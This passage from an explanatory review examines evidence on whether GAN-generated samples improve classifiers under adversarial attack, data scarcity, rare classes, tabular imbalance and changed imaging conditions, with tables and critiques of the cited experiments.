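Diffusion models still dominate this work. In February 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin described Wang, Pang and colleagues' recipe as the state of the art. They name three successors from 2024 and 2025, which all use diffusion images, so 70.69% may no longer be the record. None of these methods relies on GAN samples. Huang, Chen and Lin also use the diffusion model during training, where the classifier learns to make its internal features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the original. They report that this further improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

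### Small datasets

There is very little evidence about generators trained on data as scarce as a plant pathologist's. The GAN experiment with the smallest dataset used AFHQ, a collection of 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. Sehwag and colleagues added 300,000 StyleGAN images to adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.5% at ε = 8/255, but only from 93.3% to 93.5% at 4/255. No experiment seems to have trained a GAN on a few hundred or a few thousand images and added its samples to adversarial training.

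Xing and colleagues used only 1,000 labelled images, 500 of aeroplanes and 500 of cars, and no generator. They added other CIFAR-10 photographs without their labels, half of them aeroplanes and cars and half from other classes. As the number added grew from 200 to 18,000, robust accuracy rose from 78.7% to 87.7% with their method for choosing the weight. Those 18,000 included 9,000 real photographs of the right two classes, so the experiment tests the effect of external data.

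The closest test to use scarce examples and a trained generator was on text. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) describes training an attack generator on sentences that people had written to fool a classifier. About 1,000 human examples were enough to improve robustness against later human attacks. With fewer than 500, the gains didn't carry over to those attacks.

TinyImageNet, which has 500 training images for each of 200 classes, shows how much external data can matter. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with a million from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.30% with an EDM trained on all of ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues' TinyImageNet result of 26.66% also came from a generator trained on ImageNet, unlike their CIFAR-10 results. Factors other than the number of images per class matter too, since CIFAR-100 also has 500 per class, and an EDM trained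 only on CIFAR-100 gave 35.65%, about 7 points more than Gowal and colleagues' baseline.

A GAN trained on 200 leaves could do better or worse than these results suggest. Robust overfitting should be severe with so few images, so even crude samples might help by regularising the classifier, as the blurs did. But the GAN would probably capture less of the variety among leaves than BigGAN captured among photographs, and BigGAN gained only 1.55 points with 50,000 training images. If the pathologist tries it, she should compare the GAN with early stopping and with a Gaussian fit, which takes minutes to compute.

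She should also check how much accuracy adversarial training loses on ordinary leaves. On CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 was 95.68% accurate after ordinary training and 84.55% after adversarial training without generated images. Adding a million EDM images to adversarial training raised this to 91.13%. A weaker generator might recover much less of the lost accuracy, and adversarial training would then be a poor choice unless someone has a reason to attack her classifier.

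## Do GAN samples help with rare classes and changed conditions?

GAN samples have not reliably helped with rare classes or changed conditions. The generator has very few examples of a rare class to learn from, and a generator trained on photographs from one camera has no way to learn what photographs from another camera look like.

### Eight rare pet breeds

The most direct test on rare image classes is Gupta and Brown's *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, from March 2026. They took photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds and cut three breeds to 20 training images and five to 50. The other 29 breeds kept about 155 each. They trained a separate FastGAN on each rare breed's photographs and added 500 of its images to the training set. For comparison, they instead added 500 transformed photographs per rare breed, or 500 images from a copy of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the same photographs.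 The classifier was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, and every version also used random crops, flips and colour changes. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Images added to each rare breed | Accuracy on rare breeds | Accuracy on common breeds | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% ± 0.6 | 93.8% | 12.8 |
| 500 transformed photographs | 79.1% ± 2.0 | 93.9% | 14.8 |
| 500 from FastGAN | 77.8% ± 0.9 | 93.3% | 15.4 |
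| 500 from Stable Diffusion | 82.7% ± 1.6 | 93.8% | 11.1 |
| 250 from each generator | 80.7% ± 0.4 | 93.7% | 12.9 |

FastGAN's images lowered accuracy on the rare breeds by 3.2 points (p = 0.007). In the one seed that Gupta and Brown report in detail, accuracy on Birman cats fell from 47.5% to 30.0%, or about seven cats in a test set of 40. If that seed was typical, Birmans accounted for about two thirds of the average drop.

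To find out why, Gupta and Brown compared the unaugmented classifier's features for real and generated images. For the breeds with 20 photographs, FastGAN's images formed two or three tight clusters away from the real ones. The average distance from a generated image to the nearest real photograph was 14.68 for FastGAN and 8.93 for Stable Diffusion. They blame mode collapse. The tight clusters fit that explanation, but the distances suggest that the images were also unrealistic, because a GAN that had collapsed onto a few training photographs would produce images at distances near zero from them.

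As with the smiling faces, the classifier may have learned to recognise the GAN's artefacts instead of the class. After augmentation, 500 of the 520 training images labelled "Birman" came from the GAN, so a classifier that recognised only the artefacts would get 96% of them right. Birmans would be as rare as before among images without artefacts. Gupta and Brown didn't test this explanation.

Gupta and Brown may also have added too many images. The rare breeds went from far fewer training images than the common breeds to more than three times as many, and they didn't test a smaller increase. Adding the same number of transformed photographs also lowered accuracy. Accuracy with FastGAN's images was only 1.3 points lower than with those photographs, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that FastGAN's images lowered accuracy, but not that they lowered it more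 than transformed photographs did.

Gupta and Brown suggest that GAN augmentation becomes harmful somewhere between 20 and 50 images per class. They rightly call this a hypothesis, because they tested only those two sizes, on one dataset. They also used different breeds at each size, and some breeds are harder to tell apart than others.

Gupta and Brown's GAN may not have been a full FastGAN either. They mention FastGAN's special features when they review earlier work, but they describe training a plain network with five upsampling blocks, a four-block discriminator and the classic GAN loss. Their description of it doesn't include the skip-layer modules, the discriminator's decoders or differentiable augmentation. Training was also faster than expected. Liu and colleagues needed about an hour per 10,000 updates at the same image size and batch size, so 50,000 updates should take about five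 hours, but Gupta and Brown's took 82 minutes on a consumer graphics card. A newer card might explain part of the difference, but a simpler network seems likely. FastGAN did far worse on the 160 cat faces described earlier without its skip-layer modules and decoders, so the published version might have done less harm here.

Stable Diffusion had a large advantage because it used external data and its prompts named the breed, but its 1.7-point gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

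### When the rare group has no label

Gupta and Brown could choose how many images of each breed to generate. That isn't possible for groups without labels, and GANs tend to generate too few images of them.

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, trained GANs on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at American universities. They asked people to judge the gender and skin colour of real and generated faces. The judges rated about 20% of the real faces as having mostly feminine features, compared with 6.67% of DCGAN's. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.33% with DCGAN and 11.33% with ProGAN, a later design that produces better images. ProGAN did not clearly reduce the share of feminine faces. The judges also agreed less often about DCGAN's feminine and non-white faces, which suggests these were poorer images.

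The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Jain and colleagues' significance tests imply that the percentages for real faces come from only 50 photographs, so the true share of feminine faces could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. But chance can't easily explain a fall from 24% to 1.33%. If someone added five DCGAN faces for each real one, the non-white share of the pool would be

$$\frac{24\% + 5\times 1.33\%}{6}\approx 5\%$$

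Jain and colleagues didn't train a classifier, so they didn't measure the harm this would do. The plant pathologist would face the same risk with faint early spots. She can generate 500 images of diseased leaves, but she can't specify that 25 of them show faint spots unless she has labelled those separately in her training data.

### Tables and SMOTE

Much of the research on rare classes concerns tables, such as lists of card payments in which very few are fraudulent. The standard way to create extra rare rows is SMOTE, the 2002 method mentioned earlier that places new points between neighbours of the same class. From a rare row x, a neighbour x′ and a random number λ, it makes the row

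$$x_{\text{new}} = x+\lambda\,(x'-x),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

With λ = 0.25, SMOTE interpolates between fraudulent payments of £100 and £140 to create a new one of £110. It needs no training, but it assumes that whatever lies between two neighbouring frauds is also fraud, which can be false where the classes overlap.

On small tables, GANs have done worse than simpler oversampling methods. In *ConvGeN*, Schultz, Bej and colleagues (2022) tested two GANs designed for tables, CTGAN and CTAB-GAN, on 14 tables with between 35 and 151 rare rows each, using four classifiers and repeated cross-validation. In most cases, both GANs did worse than repeating the rare rows until the classes were balanced. They also did worse than ProWRAS, a descendant of SMOTE that adds a little noise to several neighbouring rows and then averages them.

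Schultz and colleagues trained the GANs only on the rare rows and with default settings, which probably put the GANs at a disadvantage. Their own generator, ConvGeN, matched ProWRAS. ConvGeN can produce only weighted averages of neighbouring rare rows, and it learns weights that make the results easy to distinguish from common rows. With so few rare rows, restricting what the generator could produce seems to have worked better than leaving it unrestricted.

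GANs come closer to SMOTE on large tables. For *Minority Class Oversampling for Tabular Data with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Camino, State and Hammerschmidt ran more than 160,000 experiments on three large tables. They measured F1, a single score that combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall. On card fraud, F1 was 0.814 without extra rows, 0.820 with the best plain GAN, 0.822 with repeated rows and 0.831 with SMOTE. These differences mean little because the standard deviations were 0.04 or more.

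On a census table, F1 was 0.716 with the original data and 0.731 after randomly discarding some rows from the common class. Then adding SMOTE rows gave 0.732, and adding GAN rows instead gave 0.734. Most of the gain came from discarding data. Camino and colleagues conclude that generative models tend to beat SMOTE, but say the improvements are often minor for the effort required. They also chose how many rows to discard and add by looking at test scores, which inflates the results of every method.

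Some comparisons favour GANs more clearly. *Conditional Wasserstein GAN-based Oversampling of Tabular Data for Imbalanced Learning* (2020) describes a comparison on 12 real and 10 artificial datasets in which a conditional GAN beat the older methods. The paper also warns that many such comparisons use few datasets, classifiers and measures.

SMOTE itself is not a demanding baseline. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) compared more than 40 methods, none of them GANs, on 57 tables. On tasks with three or more classes, SMOTE had the highest average F1, at 75.84%. Giving errors on rare classes more weight reached 75.83% without synthetic rows, and the same classifier with no correction reached 74.63%. On two-class tasks, a weighted loss raised F1 from 60.92% to 72.96%, while SMOTE was not among the top ten methods. Anyone who wants to use a GAN for a rare class should therefore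 first compare it with weighting, which takes one line of code.

### Higher recall without better discrimination

A classifier can appear to improve on one class merely because it predicts that class more often. Huynh, Le and colleagues give a clear example in *Genome-to-Image Translation* (November 2026). They trained a GAN on microscope images of *E. coli* from 22 blood samples, treated with one of three antibiotics. The GAN generates images of bacterial cells from the bacteria's genome, the antibiotic and whether the bacteria resist it. A classifier then has to tell resistant from susceptible bacteria.

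To simulate scarcity, they kept only a quarter of the real cells in the classifier's training set, then added half as many generated cells. They tested the classifier on new images that could come from the same blood samples as the training images, and then on images from blood samples it had never seen. Each table entry gives two averages over five seeds, one without GAN images and one with them.

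| Antibiotic | Blood samples | Recall, resistant | Precision, resistant | Recall, susceptible | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azithromycin | Shared | 71.7% → 80.0% | 99.0% → 96.7% | 97.8% → 91.1% | 0.930 → 0.929 |
| Tetracycline | Shared | 56.0% → 77.0% | 95.1% → 88.9% | 95.4% → 84.6% | 0.908 → 0.914 |
| Ciprofloxacin | Shared | 87.3% → 97.3% | 91.5% → 91.4% | 90.5% → 89.5% | 0.949 → 0.951 |
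| Azithromycin | New | 45.0% → 55.0% | 90.4% → 87.9% | 85.7% → 77.1% | 0.741 → 0.751 |
| Tetracycline | New | 24.8% → 32.0% | 70.9% → 75.1% | 55.0% → 55.0% | 0.440 → 0.432 |
| Ciprofloxacin | New | 96.0% → 96.0% | 75.7% → 78.8% | 22.5% → 35.0% | 0.758 → 0.806 |

When training and test images could share blood samples, augmentation helped the classifier find more resistant bacteria for every antibiotic, but it also made the classifier call more susceptible bacteria resistant. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for calling bacteria resistant, barely changed. Huynh and colleagues conclude that augmentation mostly shifted the decision boundary towards "resistant". This shift may be useful, because missing resistance can lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that doesn't work. But lowering the classifier's threshold would have much the same effect without a GAN.

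The gains were smaller on the new blood samples, which test the classifier under changed conditions. Only ciprofloxacin had a significant rise in AUROC. Its test set had eight images of susceptible bacteria, so the rise in recall from 22.5% to 35.0% is one more correct image on average. For tetracycline, AUROC was below the 0.5 expected from guessing, with or without the GAN.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about scarce data or rare classes. The GAN was trained on the whole training set, so its images could carry information from the three quarters of cells withheld from the classifier. Resistant bacteria were also the more common class in almost every part of the data.

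### Corrupted images

*GenFormer* (Oehri, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether generated images make classifiers more robust to blur, noise, compression and other corruptions that change an image without changing its class. It concentrated on vision transformers, which need a lot of training data because their design builds in few assumptions about images. Its main generator was the diffusion model EDM, so most of its results aren't evidence about GANs.

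One experiment, by Oehri and colleagues, included five GANs. They added 100,000 generated images to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10 and trained a small transformer, DeiT-Ti. The table shows the transformer's error rate on ordinary test images and its average error on corrupted ones.

| Images added | FID | Ordinary error | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.5% | 23.0% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1.85 | 6.5% | 17.1% |
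| StyleGAN2-ADA | 2.42 | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| ReACGAN | 3.87 | 6.0% | 15.5% |
| StyleGAN2 | 6.96 | 6.0% | 15.1% |
| BigGAN | 14.73 | 5.6% | 14.8% |
| EDM (diffusion) | 1.79 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| None, longer training | – | 5.5% | 14.4% |

All five GANs seem to help a great deal, and the one with the worst FID seems to help most, but longer training could explain most or all of this benefit. Every classifier in the first seven rows made 300 passes through its data, so those with generated images received three times as many updates as the first baseline. When Oehri and colleagues trained on the real images alone for 1,350 passes, the classifier did better than with any of the GANs. The comparison isn't exact, because that run had 50% more updates than the GAN runs. Longer training can't explain the benefit of EDM's images, which brought the errors down to 3.3% and 10.6% with the same number of updates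 as the long run.

Training length matters even more in Oehri and colleagues' results on small datasets. BreastMNIST has 780 ultrasound images in total. Adding 50,000 EDM images lowered DeiT-Ti's error from 23.1% to 9.0% on ordinary images and from 24.5% to 14.7% on corrupted ones. Both classifiers trained for 300 passes over their data, so the one with added images received more than 60 times as many updates. Oehri and colleagues checked the effect of longer training only on CIFAR-10. Training on the BreastMNIST images alone for as many updates would show how much the generated images contributed.

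A change of style was harder to overcome than blur or noise. On Tiny ImageNet, EDM's images lowered DeiT-Ti's error from 50.3% to 44.1% on ordinary photographs, but only from 92.5% to 89.6% on paintings, toys and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

### New magnifications

Ezuma and Medaiyese (April 2026) ran a cleaner test of changed conditions in *Magnification-Invariant Image Classification via Domain Generalization and Stable Sparse Embedding Signatures*. They used 7,909 microscope images of breast tumours from 82 patients, taken at four magnifications. They trained a classifier to tell benign tumours from malignant ones at three magnifications, tested it on different patients at the fourth, and repeated this with each magnification as the test set. For each test, they trained one DCGAN on benign images and one on malignant images, using only the classifier's training images,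 so the GANs had no access to the test magnification.

The table gives AUROC on the magnification left out of training. "Gradient reversal" is a rival method that adds no images. It trains a second classifier to predict the magnification from the network's internal features, while the network learns features that make this prediction fail.

| Magnification left out | No GAN | DCGAN | Gradient reversal |
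|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| 100× | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.986 |
| 200× | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.989 |
| 400× | 0.936 | 0.893 | 0.934 |

DCGAN's images helped at one magnification and hurt at the other three. Average AUROC was 0.957 without them, 0.943 with them and 0.968 with gradient reversal. Ezuma and Medaiyese used an old GAN design. They report one result per setting, and their test set contained only about 16 patients, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. They conclude that constraining what the classifier learns matters more for this problem than adding variety to its training data.

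That conclusion fits these results, but they don't include the obvious alternative of cropping the middle of a 200× image and enlarging it to roughly imitate a 400× image. This method uses knowledge of how magnification works, which a GAN trained on the other magnifications would have to learn from its training images.

The evidence on camera changes is also mixed. In the skin-lesion experiments described earlier, GAN samples helped on one set of photographs from ordinary cameras but mostly did not help on another.

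### Why one source can't supply another's variation

*Imagining an Engineer* (2018), an earlier version of the study of professors' faces, points out that a GAN can at best capture the distribution of its training data. Even a perfect copy of that distribution may not be enough when conditions change.

In the earlier leaf example, brownness follows N(−1, 1) for healthy leaves and N(1, 1) for diseased ones. If the pathologist's GAN learns both distributions perfectly, a classifier trained on its samples has its boundary at 0 and misclassifies 15.9% of each class. If a colleague then uses a camera that adds 1 to every measurement, healthy leaves follow N(0, 1) and diseased leaves N(2, 1). The classifier now misclassifies 50% of healthy leaves and 2.3% of diseased ones, so its average error rises to 26.1%. Moving the boundary to 1 would bring the error back to 15.9%.

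More samples from the GAN can't move the boundary to 1, because the GAN learns from the pathologist's 200 photographs, which are the same whichever camera her colleague owns. If the colleague's camera subtracted 1 instead, the best boundary would be −1, and a boundary at 1 would miss 84% of diseased leaves. The pathologist can't tell from her photographs which way to move the boundary. The same argument applies to a new hospital, where the scanner and the mix of patients may both differ.

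An assumption about how conditions change can solve the problem. If the pathologist knows that a camera shifts the colour of the whole leaf equally, she can cancel the shift by training the classifier on the difference between the spots and the rest of the leaf. Random colour changes during training rely on a similar assumption, and gradient reversal relies on magnification being irrelevant to the diagnosis. GANs usually rely on a much less specific assumption, that images change smoothly as the noise vector changes. This can fill gaps between photographs from one camera, but it doesn't show how photographs from another camera would differ.

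A GAN might still help if her own photographs show the features she needs, but not together. For example, all her diseased leaves might have been photographed under cloud, but some healthy ones in sunshine. A conditional GAN that shares features between classes could in principle combine a brown spot with a sunny background. But its discriminator never receives a real photograph of a diseased leaf in sunshine, so training discourages that combination.

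The pathologist could use unlabelled photographs from her colleague's camera to train CycleGAN, which translates images from one collection into the style of another. She could then make her own images look like her colleague's and keep their original labels. But the translation can also change features that matter for classification. When Jain and colleagues used CycleGAN to make celebrities look like engineering professors, it lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and gave women more masculine features. If most of the colleague's leaves are healthy, CycleGAN could remove the brown spots from diseased leaves as well as change their colours, and the images would still be labelled "diseased".
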